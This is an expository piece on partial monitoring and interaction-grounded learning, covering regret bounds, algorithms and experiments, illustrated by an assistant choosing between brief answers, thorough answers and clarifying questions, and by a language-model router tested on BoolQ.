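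After m questions, the number of "thorough" replies averages m/2 + εm in the first world and m/2 − εm in the second. These averages are 2εm apart, while chance typically moves the count by about √m/2 in either direction. At m = 1/(16ε²), the gap between the averages is only as large as this variation. At m = 1/ε², it is four times as large, and the assistant can tell the worlds apart fairly reliably. It therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² questions, which add about 0.2/ε² to its regret. If it doesn't ask that many, it will give the worse answer about half the time in at least one of the worlds, for a regret of about εT.

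A hostile opponent picks the ε that makes the cheaper of these two options as expensive as possible, which happens when they are equal:

0.2/ε² = εT, so ε = (0.2/T)^(1/3).

The regret is then about 0.2^(1/3) × T^(2/3). This is the worst case because a larger ε would let the assistant find the answer sooner, and a smaller ε would make a wrong answer matter less. For a million requests, the worst split is about 50.6% to 49.4%. By this estimate, the assistant needs about 29,000 questions to find the answer, for a regret of about 5,800.

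If a question loses k more than an answer at the border, the estimated regret becomes k^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Making k eight times as large only doubles this estimate, because the assistant then does best to ask a quarter as many questions and accept more mistakes.

This estimate assumes that the assistant either asks enough questions or hardly learns anything. A proof has to cover every strategy in between, including those that decide when to stop by looking at the replies. Kirschner and colleagues use the *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality*, which states that for any event A,

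P₁(A) + P₂(not A) ≥ ½ exp(−D).

P₁ and P₂ are probabilities in the two worlds. D is the *relative entropy* between the two distributions of everything the learner observes, and it measures how well the learner's data can distinguish the first world from the second. If D is small, no event can be rare in the first world and near certain in the second.

In the running example, answers reveal nothing, so only questions add to D. Each adds about 8ε². If the assistant asks Q questions on average in the first world, D is therefore about 8ε²Q. Now let A be the event that the assistant does anything other than answer thoroughly on a particular request. In the first world, that loses at least 2ε more than the best action. In the second world, answering thoroughly loses 2ε more. Adding up the inequality over all T requests gives

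R₁ + R₂ ≥ εT exp(−8ε²Q), and also R₁ ≥ 0.2Q.

We set ε = T^(−1/3) and consider any strategy. If Q is at least T^(2/3), the second inequality gives a regret of at least 0.2 T^(2/3). If Q is smaller, the exponent in the first inequality is at least −8, so that inequality also gives a regret of at least a fixed multiple of T^(2/3).

Lattimore and Szepesvári use a similar argument to prove the bound for every hard game. They start at a border where two neighbouring actions tie, then shift the outcome frequencies to change which is better. The shift must not change the feedback from either action or from any others that tie with them along the border.

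The seller with three prices illustrates the construction. Suppose 42.5% of customers would pay at most 1, 10% at most 2, and 47.5% at most 3. Prices 1 and 3 tie with an average loss of 1.05, while price 2 has an average loss of 1.325. If a share ε of customers moves from the second group to the first, price 1 becomes better than price 3 by ε. If it moves the other way, price 3 becomes better by ε. In both worlds, everyone buys at price 1 and 47.5% buy at price 3. The seller can distinguish the two worlds only by charging 2, which loses about 0.275 more each time, so the same calculation gives T^(2/3).

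At this point in the original proof, Bartók and colleagues checked that the shift left the feedback of the two neighbours unchanged, but did not check this for the other actions that tie with them. Lattimore and Szepesvári corrected this small error. Those other actions matter in the running example at c = 1/2, where asking a question reveals the shift without incurring the fixed extra loss that the T^(2/3) bound relies on.

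### When the informative action is nearly the best one

At c = 0.25, asking and answering briefly tie when a quarter of users want thorough answers. Suppose that share is 0.25 + ε in one world and 0.25 − ε in the other. Asking is best in the first world, and a brief answer is best in the second, where asking loses only ε more. The assistant still needs on the order of 1/ε² questions to tell the worlds apart, but each question now adds at most ε to its regret, for a total of about 1/ε. If it never finds out which world it is in, its regret is still about εT. These two regrets are equal when ε = 1/√T, and the regret is then about √T.

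The learner needs the same amount of evidence to settle a close decision in easy and hard games. In an easy game, the loss from gathering each piece of evidence shrinks as the decision gets closer, while in a hard game it stays fixed.

At c = 0.51, the fixed part of a question's extra loss is only 0.01, which is negligible while ε is much larger. The worst ε in an easy game is about 1/√T, so the difficulty of a hard game begins to affect the assistant only after roughly 10,000 requests.

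Antos and colleagues prove that better feedback cannot push regret below √T in any finite game in which no single action is always best. Their proof holds even if the learner sees the outcome after every round, whatever it did. After T rounds, the relative entropy between two worlds with shares of 1/2 ± ε is only about 8ε²T. At ε = 1/√T this is a constant, so the learner still confuses the two worlds with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. The remaining regret comes from the variation in users' wishes, and no feedback about past wishes can remove it.

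### A million rounds

For a million rounds, the growth terms are 1,000 for easy games and 10,000 for hard ones, but they leave out constants that can matter as much as the difference between the two classes. The next table covers three versions of the assistant, which are hopeless, hard and easy, in that order. It compares the growth term for each with lower and upper bounds that include the constants. The lower bounds follow from the two-world inequalities above, with ε chosen to make them as large as possible.

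| Version of the assistant | Growth term | Regret is at least | Some learner guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot ask | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Asks at c = 0.7 | 10,000 | about 1,050 | about 51,000 |
| Asks at c = 0.25 | 1,000 | about 33 | about 7,700 |

The last two guarantees come from general theorems in Lattimore and Szepesvári. With k actions, they bound regret by v k^(3/2) √(8T ln k) in easy games and by 3 (Tkv)^(2/3) (½ ln k)^(1/3) in hard ones, where v is the largest value that the witness functions must take (1/2 at c = 0.25 and 1 at c = 0.7). These bounds cover every game in a class, so they can be far from exact for a particular one. For example, if wishes arrive at random, the assistant at c = 0.7 can ask roughly 4,900 questions and then always give the more popular answer. Its expected regret over the million requests is then at most about 3,500, whatever share of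 users want thorough answers. The smallest regret a learner can guarantee against random wishes therefore lies between about 1,050 and 3,500, well below the growth term of 10,000.

Theorists know little about how these constants depend on the game. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that work on general lower bounds has so far focused on growth with T, and they list the constants as an open problem.

Some easy games have large constants. Lattimore and Szepesvári's paper on the full classification includes a game with two actions and F feedback symbols where regret is at least (F − 1)√T/45 for large enough T. The outcomes form a chain of F − 1 pairs, and the two worlds differ by a small shift of probability within every pair. One action produces the same symbol for both members of a pair, so it reveals nothing about the shift. The other action groups the outcomes differently and reveals only what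 happens at the two ends of the chain. But the shift changes the losses in every pair, so a longer chain increases the difference in loss without adding visible evidence. With 1,000 symbols, the bound is about 22√T.

The growth rates are more reliable for predicting the effect of more data. To halve the average regret per request, a learner at the optimal rate needs about four times as many requests in an easy game and eight times as many in a hard one. In a hopeless game, more requests don't help.

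### One user with one goal

The worst cases above require a population of users whose wishes are almost evenly divided. A single user with a fixed goal is often much easier to serve, even if the replies are unreliable.

Suppose the user has one of M possible goals, and let P_g(s) be the probability of reply s under goal g. The *overlap* between two goals is

ρ = Σₛ √(P_g(s) P_h(s)).

The overlap between two possible goals is 1 if the user would give each reply with the same probability under both, and 0 if no reply could occur under both. For example, suppose a user either always wants brief answers or always wants thorough ones, but gives the wrong reply 20% of the time. The overlap between these two goals is 2√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8.

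After m questions, the assistant picks the goal under which the replies it received are most probable. It can prefer a wrong goal h to the true goal g only if the replies are at least as probable under h as under g. In that case, the ratio of their probability under h to their probability under g is at least 1, and so is its square root. The expected value of that square root is ρ^m, so the chance that the assistant prefers h to g is at most ρ^m.

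If every pair of goals has an overlap of at most ρ, which must be below 1, and a wrong answer loses at most 1, the regret is therefore at most

cm + (M − 1) T ρ^m.

The first term is the loss from the questions, and the second covers the chance that the assistant settles on a wrong goal and keeps it for all T requests. Asking m = ln((M − 1)T) / ln(1/ρ) questions reduces the second term to 1, so the number of questions grows only logarithmically with T.

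For the user with 80% reliable replies, 62 questions are enough for a million requests. At c = 0.7, the regret is below 45, compared with at least 1,050 in the worst case for a population with shifting wishes. 93 questions are enough for a billion requests, or for a million requests with 1,000 possible goals if the replies can distinguish every pair of goals equally well.

A learner's loss must grow at least logarithmically with the number of requests, T, if its answers reveal nothing about the goal and the user's replies to its questions are noisy. Each question to this user adds about 0.83 to the relative entropy between the two goals, so the chance of a wrong conclusion after m questions cannot shrink much faster than e^(−0.83m). An assistant that asks far fewer than ln T / 0.83 questions, or about 17 for a million requests, leaves too large a chance of being wrong on most of them.

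The logarithm disappears if the user's reactions to the answers are informative. Suppose the user responds to every answer with a noisy sign of approval or annoyance, and the overlap between the two goals is at most 0.8 whichever answer the assistant gives. Then the assistant never needs to ask and can always give the answer that suits the more probable goal. After t reactions, its chance of being wrong is at most 0.8^t, so the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5, however long it works for that user.

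A goal can be hard to learn even if it stays fixed. In the linear games of Kirschner and colleagues, the hidden vector θ never changes, and the T^(2/3) and √T bounds still apply. In hard games, their two worlds are θ + T^(−1/3)v and θ − T^(−1/3)v, where v is a direction that the nearly best actions don't reveal. The logarithmic rate depends on a fixed margin between possible goals. If goals can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, there is no such margin, and an opponent can always choose two that are too close to separate in the time available.

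Learning can be fast even when wishes vary, if there is a margin. If the assistant knows that at least 70% of users want the same kind of answer but doesn't know which kind, about 160 questions are enough for a million requests. Bartók and colleagues prove a similar result for locally observable games in which the outcome frequencies stay fixed and the learner doesn't know the margin. Their bound on regret grows like log T divided by the gaps between the best action and the others. As a gap approaches zero, this bound becomes useless and the √T rate applies instead.

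### What the bounds take for granted

Minimax bounds describe the worst case for each number of requests T, and the worst-case population changes with T. At c = 0.7, that population is split about 50.6% to 49.4% for a million requests, and is ten times closer to an even split for a billion. A regret of order T^(2/3) is therefore not a forecast for any particular group of users. If their preferences are clearly lopsided, the assistant will do much better.

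In the two-world proofs, the learner knows both matrices and may even know that it is in one of just two worlds. The lower bounds therefore also hold for a learner that knows less, such as one that doesn't know what the replies mean. The upper bounds don't carry over, because they rely on the learner using the feedback matrix to turn symbols into estimates of loss differences.

A lower bound also applies only to the feedback listed in the matrix. The game in which answers reveal nothing is the wrong model if users tend to close the window sooner after getting the wrong kind of answer and the assistant can observe this. A better algorithm cannot make up for the missing feedback in a hopeless game, but a designer can look for such a signal or add one.

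Antos and colleagues assume a passive environment, in which outcomes don't depend on the learner's earlier actions. They note that their upper bound relies on this assumption and that, to their knowledge, their results don't extend to opponents that react. Users who stop replying after too many questions would violate this assumption. The usual definition of regret would also become misleading, because it compares the assistant with a single action repeated on the same sequence of wishes, when repeating that action might have led to a different sequence.

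Even when every assumption holds, low regret doesn't make each round safe, because regret is summed over all rounds. If one kind of mistake loses 1,000 times as much as an ordinary wrong answer, a regret of 3,500 could include three such mistakes. Expected regret can also be low despite a small chance of complete failure. In the example with 62 questions, the assistant has a chance of up to one in a million of misjudging the user and getting every later answer wrong. Over a million requests, this adds at most 1 to the expected regret, no more than a single wrong answer would.

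In a hard game, a learner can keep its regret low only by repeatedly taking an action that it knows is not the best. This may be acceptable when the action is asking an irritating question. If the action could injure someone, a designer might reasonably forbid it, but the game becomes hopeless if no other action reveals the same information.

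## How does a learner reach these limits?

An algorithm for partial monitoring must estimate loss differences from feedback and take informative actions often enough to keep those estimates accurate. The second task is harder because the learner must decide how much loss to accept for information whose value it doesn't yet know.

### Learning from estimated losses

*Exponential weights* is a standard algorithm for learners that see every loss. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−η × the action's total loss so far), where the learning rate η controls how quickly the probabilities change. A learner that never sees a loss can run the same algorithm on estimates of the differences between the actions' losses, because adding the same amount to every action's loss leaves the probabilities unchanged.

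The learner computes the estimates by dividing the witness function's values by the probability of the action it took, as before. Suppose asking has a loss of c = 0.25, and the assistant currently answers briefly with probability 0.4, answers thoroughly with probability 0.4, and asks with probability 0.2. It asks, and the user replies "thorough". The table shows the update for η = 0.1, with each action's loss measured relative to the loss from asking.

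| Action | Witness value | Estimate (value ÷ 0.2) | Factor exp(−0.1 × estimate) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer briefly | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.687 | 0.296 |
| Answer thoroughly | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.133 | 0.488 |
| Ask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.215 |

The true difference between a brief answer and a question was 0.75 for this user, so the estimate of 3.75 is five times too large. On the four-fifths of requests where the assistant doesn't ask, its estimate is 0, so the average estimate equals the true difference.

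The estimate is right on average but noisy, and more so when questions are rare. If the assistant asks with probability p, the average squared estimate is of order 1/p. The simplest remedy is to ask at a fixed rate. Leaving out constants, the regret is then at most about

1/η + ηT/p + pT.

The first two terms come from running exponential weights on noisy estimates, and the third is the loss from asking. The best η makes the first two terms about √(T/p) each. Setting p = T^(−1/3) then makes all three terms the same order, so the total is of order T^(2/3), the optimal rate for hard games.

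In an easy game, the optimal regret grows as √T, and exploring at a fixed rate isn't enough to achieve it. The learner has to explore more when a decision is close and less when it isn't. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that easy games are the hardest to design algorithms for.

### Comparing neighbours

Lattimore and Szepesvári designed *NeighborhoodWatch2* for locally observable games, improving on an earlier algorithm by Foster and Rakhlin. Its inputs are the two matrices, a learning rate and a small rate of forced exploration. It runs a separate copy of exponential weights for each Pareto-optimal action, comparing that action only with its neighbours. At c = 0.25, the copy for brief answers chooses between answering briefly and asking, the copy for thorough answers between answering thoroughly and asking, and the copy for asking among all three.

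The algorithm then combines these local distributions into one. An imaginary token sits on an action and repeatedly moves to an action drawn from the local distribution of the action it is on. The combined distribution is the share of time the token spends on each action in the long run. Before any feedback arrives, every local distribution is uniform, and these shares are 2/7 for each answer and 3/7 for asking. Asking gets the largest share because the token must pass through it to get from one answer to the other.

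This construction limits the noise. When the learner often takes an action, it also often takes the actions that have a large weight in that action's local distribution. It therefore has enough data for the comparisons that affect its choices.

Degenerate actions need a further step, because they are never the only best choice and have no local copies of their own. At c = 1/2, the loss from asking is the average of the losses from the two answers. The algorithm can therefore move equal amounts of probability from both answers to asking without changing the expected loss, whatever the user wants. If the combined distribution gives 90% to brief answers and 10% to thorough ones, the algorithm takes a sixth of the smaller share from each, so it asks on about 3.3% of requests. It asks less often as the smaller share shrinks, because asking only helps it decide between the two answers.

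With a suitable learning rate, the regret is at most a constant times √T with high probability. The constant depends on the game and can be very large, partly because the algorithm only ensures that each action does well against its neighbours, and the best action may be several neighbours away. In the running example at c = 0.25, an action's gap to the best action is at most 4/3 of its gap to its best neighbour, but this factor can be arbitrarily large in other games.

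### Optimising the exploration

NeighborhoodWatch2 can also spread its probability wastefully. After the update in the table above, exponential weights gives 29.6% to brief answers and 48.8% to thorough ones. Whatever the user wants, one brief and one thorough answer together lose 1, and two questions together lose 0.5. The assistant should therefore move 29.6 percentage points from each answer to asking, so that it never answers briefly, answers thoroughly 19.2% of the time and asks 80.8%. This lowers its expected loss by 0.148 for any user and gets it nearly four times as many replies.

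*Exploration by optimisation*, also by Lattimore and Szepesvári, finds such improvements automatically. In every round, it starts from the distribution q that exponential weights produces. It then solves a convex optimisation problem to jointly choose the distribution p from which it draws the action and the function that turns the feedback into loss estimates. The problem minimises the sum of three terms for the worst possible outcome: the extra loss from using p instead of q, the bias of the estimates, and a penalty for their noise. In the running example at c = 0.25, the solution never gives positive probability to both answers at once.

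The same algorithm achieves the right growth rate under full information and bandit feedback and in easy and hard games, and one version sets its own learning rate as it runs. For easy games without degenerate actions, with k actions and at most m symbols per action, its regret is at most 2k^(3/2) m √(3T ln k). This bound avoids the arbitrarily large constants of earlier algorithms but is still loose, at about 38,000 for a million requests when c = 0.25. The previous section's guarantee of 7,700 came from a proof that such a learner exists, without constructing one.

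For hard games and games with degenerate actions, the constants can still grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári believe this is unavoidable. The learner must also solve a new optimisation problem in each round. The method does not use side information, such as the text of a prompt.

Di Gennaro and colleagues simplify the method for linear games in which the hidden vector may change every round. They fix the form of the loss estimates in advance, using a variant of least squares, so the learner only has to optimise the distribution over actions. Earlier guarantees for this setting measured a game's difficulty by a generalised information ratio, which doesn't make clear how the difficulty depends on the feedback. Di Gennaro and colleagues replace this ratio with *alignment constants* that can be calculated from the feedback.

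In an easy game, the learner can compare any action with the best one using a weighted sum of observations from actions that do at least as well as that action. The constant β measures how large the weights must be in the worst case. With d features and observations of bounded size, the regret is of order β√(dT ln k). In a hard game, the sum may use observations from every action, and the regret grows as T^(2/3).

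In the earlier game where the learner observes a blend of its own loss, with weight ε, and the average loss of all actions, β is at most 2/ε. The regret bound is therefore proportional to 1/ε. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, so the best achievable regret is about a hundred times as large at ε = 0.01 as at ε = 1.

Their analysis assumes that the hidden vector can point in any direction. It therefore doesn't give tight bounds for finite games, where the vector must be a list of frequencies. It also covers only finitely many actions.

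### Why optimism can fail

Bandit algorithms often use *optimism*, which means choosing the action with the smallest plausible loss. This works because the learner sees the loss of the action it takes. If that loss is higher than the optimistic estimate, the learner corrects the estimate and switches to another action.

In partial monitoring, an optimistic learner may never find out that it is wrong. Suppose that asking a question incurs a loss of c = 0.7 and the assistant knows nothing about its users. An optimistic assistant answers without asking, because either answer might have a loss of 0. It gets no feedback from answering, so it faces the same choice on the next request. If it always answers briefly and 70% of users want thorough answers, its regret grows by 0.4 with every request. The assistant also never asks when c = 0.25, even though asking would then be the best action for these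 users.

In *Thompson sampling*, another popular bandit method, the learner draws a plausible goal at random and takes the best action for that goal. At c = 0.25, the learner asks whenever the drawn share of thorough requests lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so it does learn. At c = 0.7, asking is not the best action for any share, so the learner never asks. Kirschner and colleagues point out that neither method keeps the average regret shrinking in every game where this is possible.

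### Regret per unit of information

Their alternative is *information-directed sampling*, which gives credit to an action for what it reveals. For linear games with a fixed goal, the learner needs the features, the observation matrices, the set of possible goals and a bound on the noise. In each round it

1. estimates the goal by least squares and forms a set of goals that remain plausible,
2. computes for each action the largest regret it could have under any plausible goal,
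3. computes how much each action's feedback would shrink the uncertainty about the goal, and
4. draws an action from the distribution that minimises (expected regret)² / (expected information).

The best distribution never needs more than two actions. In the running example at c = 0.7, suppose that the plausible share of users who want thorough answers runs from 0.48 to 0.54, with the estimate in the middle. The maximum regret is g = 0.04 for a thorough answer, when the share is 0.48, and D = 0.24 for a question, when the share is 0.54. Only the question provides information. The ratio is smallest when the assistant asks with probability g/(D − g) = 0.04/0.20, or 20%.

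If the plausible range later narrows to between 0.499 and 0.52, the assistant asks on only about 0.9% of requests. Once the whole range lies above one half, a thorough answer has no plausible regret and the assistant stops asking, though it may occasionally ask again because the range widens slightly over time. In the first case, the expected regret of the mixture is 0.08, exactly twice that of always answering thoroughly. Kirschner and colleagues prove that the estimated regret is never more than twice the smallest available, so the algorithm stays close to its current best guess while it explores.

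The ratio uses squared regret because of the form of the regret bound. If the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the total regret is at most about √(TΨ × total information). The total information grows only logarithmically with T, so a bounded ratio gives a rate of √T, up to logarithmic factors. In hard games the ratio can't stay bounded, because each question has a fixed loss but yields less and less information. The ratio grows like 1/g, which leads to a rate of T^(2/3). The learner doesn't need to be told which class its game belongs to.

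The guarantees assume a fixed goal and a known bound on the noise, so they don't cover a hostile opponent. The learner must also compare every pair of actions in each round to compute the possible regrets. A faster method for choosing the distribution looks at each action only once and gets within a factor of 4/3 of the best ratio. But even one pass is too slow when the actions are all the possible rankings of a long list.

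### Partial monitoring as regression

The methods so far either ignore side information or, like the contextual version of information-directed sampling, assume that its effect is linear. The operator of a service that routes prompts to language models would rather use whatever prediction model works best. Balagopalan and colleagues make this possible by separating prediction from exploration.

A regression model learns from past prompts, actions and feedback symbols to predict the probability of every outcome for each prompt. Multiplying these probabilities by the loss matrix gives an estimated loss for each action, and a simple formula turns the losses into a distribution over actions. The model only has to predict the feedback well for the actions that the learner takes, so its outcome probabilities can be wrong if they would produce the same feedback as the true ones.

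The formula must keep two things small: the estimated loss compared with the best action, and the error in loss comparisons that could go unnoticed in the feedback. Balagopalan and colleagues combine them into a score V, in which the second part has weight 1/γ. They show that

regret ≤ T × V + γ × (total prediction error).

An existing general method, which minimises a related quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, achieves the same growth rates. But in every round it has to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Balagopalan and colleagues use two explicit formulas instead.

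For hard games, the learner uses *ε-greedy* exploration. It takes the action with the smallest estimated loss with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among all actions. This exploration is needed because the informative action may look bad on every prompt and still be the only way to compare two good actions. With any formula that makes bad-looking actions very rare, the learner would get too little of this information. Exploration adds at most ε to V, and the unnoticed error adds about 1/(γε), so the best choice is ε ≈ 1/√γ. V is then also about 1/√γ, and setting γ to about T^(2/3) gives a regret of order T^(2/3).

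For easy games, they use *inverse-gap weighting*. If b is the action with the smallest estimated loss, every other Pareto-optimal action a gets the probability

pₐ = 1 / (k + κ × (estimated loss of a − estimated loss of b)),

and b gets the rest. Suppose that c = 0.25 and the model predicts that a prompt calls for a thorough answer with probability 0.3. The estimated losses are then 0.25 for asking, 0.30 for a brief answer and 0.70 for a thorough one. With κ = 100, the assistant answers briefly with probability 1/8 and thoroughly with probability 1/48, and asks otherwise.

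An action's gap multiplied by its probability is never more than 1/κ, so exploration loses little however bad an action looks. The learner still gets enough information because, in an easy game, a path of neighbours leads from any Pareto-optimal action to the action that currently looks best, and estimated losses never rise along this path. Inverse-gap weighting makes each action on the path at least as likely as the one before it, so the learner can estimate every comparison from actions that it takes often enough. This brings V down to about 1/γ, and γ ≈ √T gives a regret of order √T.

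At c = 0.7, the formula would fail because asking is not Pareto-optimal and gets no probability. Even if the designer added asking to the list, its gap would always be at least 0.2. With κ of order √T, the assistant would ask only on the order of √T questions, while the worst populations require about T^(2/3).

These results assume that outcomes are random and that the model can represent the true rule linking prompts to outcomes. They also exclude degenerate actions, such as asking at exactly c = 1/2, although Balagopalan and colleagues conjecture that inverse-gap weighting still works in such cases. If the prompts come from a fixed distribution, a variant retrains the model only about log T times, but its bounds are somewhat weaker.

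### Two experiments

Balagopalan and colleagues tested inverse-gap weighting on two easy games. The first has the same matrices as the running example, with asking losses between 0.1 and 0.45. They used synthetic data with ten features and ran 3,000 rounds for each of 20 random seeds. They compared inverse-gap weighting with explore-then-commit, which explores first and then commits to what it has learned, with CBPSide, which uses confidence intervals, and with a randomised version of CBPSide. Inverse-gap weighting consistently beat explore-then-commit and the original CBPSide. It beat the randomised version only at some asking losses, though it needs less computation.

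This test is fairly easy. According to the appendix, the right label depends only on whether a weighted average of the features reaches 0.5, so a learner that knew the weights would never need to ask. The main text instead describes a logistic model, in which labels would normally be random.

In the second experiment, a router chose between a weak and a strong language model for each of 12,648 prompts from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions. The weak model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and the strong one was Llama-2-13B-Chat. For each prompt, the router received 138 numbers describing the weak model's uncertainty, its internal state and the prompt itself. Querying the strong model always incurred a loss of 1, while serving a wrong answer from the weak model incurred a loss between 1.8 and 3.3. Given the true probability that the weak model was wrong, a router minimizing expected loss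 would query the strong model when that probability exceeded 56% if a wrong answer lost 1.8, or 30% if it lost 3.3.

The experiments compared two versions of inverse-gap weighting, one with a linear model and one with boosted decision trees, which can capture nonlinear patterns. They also tested CBPSide, explore-then-commit with each kind of model, the Thompson sampling method from *Apple Tasting Revisited*, and random routing. Both versions of inverse-gap weighting had a lower average total loss than CBPSide over 20 random orderings of the prompts. The version with decision trees also beat Thompson sampling and had the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of queries to the strong model.

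Explore-then-commit remained competitive, even though its regret grows like T^(2/3) in theory. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of prompts relative to features. An algorithm with a better growth rate may need far more than 12,648 rounds to show a meaningful advantage.

The comparison favours every method somewhat, because each method's exploration setting was chosen separately for each loss value, using the same 20 orderings on which performance was then measured. A deployed router couldn't do this, since it never sees its total loss. The paper therefore calls the comparison exploratory. The experiment also counts a weak model's answer as wrong whenever it differs from the strong model's, even if the strong model is wrong. It therefore shows that the router can learn when the two models will disagree, which helps users only to the extent that the strong model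 is right.

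## What if the learner does not know what the feedback means?

The algorithms so far use the feedback matrix to look up which outcomes could have produced a symbol. In interaction-grounded learning, the learner has no such matrix, so it must learn both a *policy*, which chooses one of K actions for each context, and a reward decoder, which interprets the signals. The latent reward is always 1 or 0.

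Xie and colleagues had brain–computer interfaces in mind, among other uses. Engineers usually train the software for these devices on many labelled recordings, and may have to retrain it when the sensors shift. A patient who is conscious but cannot move or speak may be unable to supply any labels.

### Approval and disapproval are interchangeable

The earlier problem of users who reply in a private code also arises when they are reacting to the assistant's answers. Suppose users say "A" after brief answers to programming questions or thorough answers to medical ones, and "B" after any other answer. If "A" expresses approval, the assistant should always give the kinds of answers that get an "A", but if it expresses annoyance, the assistant should do the opposite.

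Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* that every such problem has a mirror image in which the rewards and the meanings of the signals are both swapped. The learner sees the same data in both problems, but an answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. By the earlier argument about two goals with identical feedback, the learner's regret is therefore at least T/2 in one of them. To avoid this, the learner needs some knowledge about rewards that doesn't come from the signals.

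The learner also needs an assumption about how the signals arise. If the signal only repeats the request and the answer, someone who already knew the goal could work out the reward from it exactly, but the learner would get nothing new.

### A policy that is known to be bad

Let V(π) be the average latent reward of a policy π, and let ψ(y) be the decoder's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the reward behind a signal y. The learner can compute the average decoded reward, V(π, ψ), but not V(π). Choosing the policy and decoder with the highest decoded reward would fail, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every signal gives every policy a decoded reward of 1.

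Xie and colleagues instead compare each policy with a baseline b that the designer knows to be bad, such as acting at random. They assume that the signal depends only on the reward. The decoder then has some average output ψ₁ after a reward of 1 and ψ₀ after a reward of 0, whatever the context and action were. Any policy π earns a reward of 1 in a share V(π) of rounds, so

V(π, ψ) = V(π) ψ₁ + (1 − V(π)) ψ₀.

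Subtracting the same expression for the baseline gives

V(π, ψ) − V(b, ψ) = (V(π) − V(b)) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The left side is a score that the learner can estimate. The right side is the policy's true advantage over the baseline times the decoder's quality, which is 1 for a perfect decoder, 0 for a useless one and −1 for one that always gets the reward backwards. A decoder that outputs 1 for every signal now has a score of 0.

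The decoder doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it outputs 1 for 80% of the signals that follow a right answer and for 30% of those that follow a wrong one, so its quality is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A policy that is right 60% of the time then has a decoded reward of 0.60, and a baseline that is right 10% of the time has one of 0.35. The difference of 0.25 is half the true advantage. Every policy's advantage shrinks by the same factor, so any decoder with positive quality ranks the policies correctly.

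The score is also positive when both of its factors are negative. This happens when the policy is worse than the baseline and the decoder is reversed, so the learner may rate the policy as good. The table compares the two solutions for the case where decoding can be perfect, the best policy is always right, and the worst policy is always wrong.

| Baseline | Its true reward | Score of the best policy with the right decoder | Score of the worst policy with the reversed decoder |
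|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among ten actions, one of them right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Random choice between two actions, one of them right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of two actions every time, right on 30% of requests | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Random choice among ten actions, seven of them right | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With ten actions and one right answer, the right solution scores much higher than the reversed one. A reversed solution can never score more than the baseline's true reward, which is 0.1 here, so a score clearly above that proves that the decoder has the correct sign. With two actions and a random baseline, the two solutions tie, as in the example with "A" and "B". A different baseline can break the tie. For example, if the designer knows that brief answers suit only 30% of requests, the baseline can be to always answer briefly.

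In the last row, the designer wrongly believes that random actions are mostly wrong, and the learner settles on the worst policy instead of the best. This is a realistic danger for a chatbot because several answers to a question may satisfy the user, whereas random guesses are usually wrong when the task is to pick one label out of ten. A designer could deliberately create a worse baseline, for example by having the chatbot sometimes give answers meant for other requests. This would annoy users, and it would work only if they reacted to these answers as they do to ordinary mistakes.

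### How much data the sign requires

With limited data, chance can make the reversed solution look better. Xie and colleagues therefore require a margin η > 0 such that the best policy and decoder satisfy

(V(π) − V(b)) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀) ≥ V(b) + η.

Their algorithm starts with about 2K²/η² random actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 300 actions in the first row of the table, where η is 0.8, and it would be 20,000 at η = 0.1.

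After this phase, the algorithm alternates between taking a single random action and following the best policy found so far for a run of rounds. The run after the i-th random action lasts about √i rounds. The first n random actions and their runs therefore take on the order of n^(3/2) rounds, so about T^(2/3) of the first T actions are random. Mistakes during the runs add a similar amount of regret. Leaving out the starting phase and logarithmic factors, the total regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), divided by the quality of the best decoder. Its growth with T matches the optimal rate for hard games in partial monitoring, although the learner here has to work out what the feedback means.

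The assumption that signals depend only on the reward is plausible for some human signals, such as the personal words for approval and disapproval that Xie and colleagues imagine an owner using with a smart speaker. They concede that it is unreasonable for raw brain recordings, in which each signal is correlated with earlier ones, but reply that neuroscientists routinely estimate the effects of known conditions, subtract them and analyse what remains. This method removes only the influences that someone has thought to measure. For a chatbot, those would have to include the length of the answer, which affects users' behaviour regardless of quality.

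### Digits as signals

Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The context is an image, and the action is a guess at which of the ten digits it shows. The signal is another image, a handwritten 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The learner doesn't know that a 1 means the guess was right, or even that the signals are digits.

| What the learner sees in training | Accuracy |
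|---|---|
| The correct digit (supervised learning) | 90.6% |
| Whether its guess was right (bandit feedback) | 85.6% |
| An image of a 1 or a 0 (interaction-grounded learning) | 82.2% |

Each figure is an average over 16 runs with 60,000 examples. The standard deviations for the last two rows are more than four percentage points, so not knowing what the signals meant made little difference. However, the test satisfies both assumptions by design.

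Even in this easy case, training often settled on the reversed solution. The score has a local peak there, where an optimiser that improves the policy and decoder in small steps can get stuck. Xie and colleagues restarted training whenever the score stayed too low. They also flipped the decoder if it counted more than half of the random guesses as right. Both fixes again rely on knowing that random guesses are mostly wrong.

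Xie and colleagues prove that a learner cannot always succeed with the simpler approach of sorting the signals into two groups by appearance and treating one group as approval. That approach would work for ones and zeros, but their counterexample uses ten environments, one for each digit. In environment 7, for example, a right guess produces an image of a 7, and a wrong guess produces an image of one of the other nine digits at random. Random guesses are right 10% of the time, so 7 makes up 10% of the signals. The other nine digits split the remaining 90% equally, so each of them also makes up 10%.

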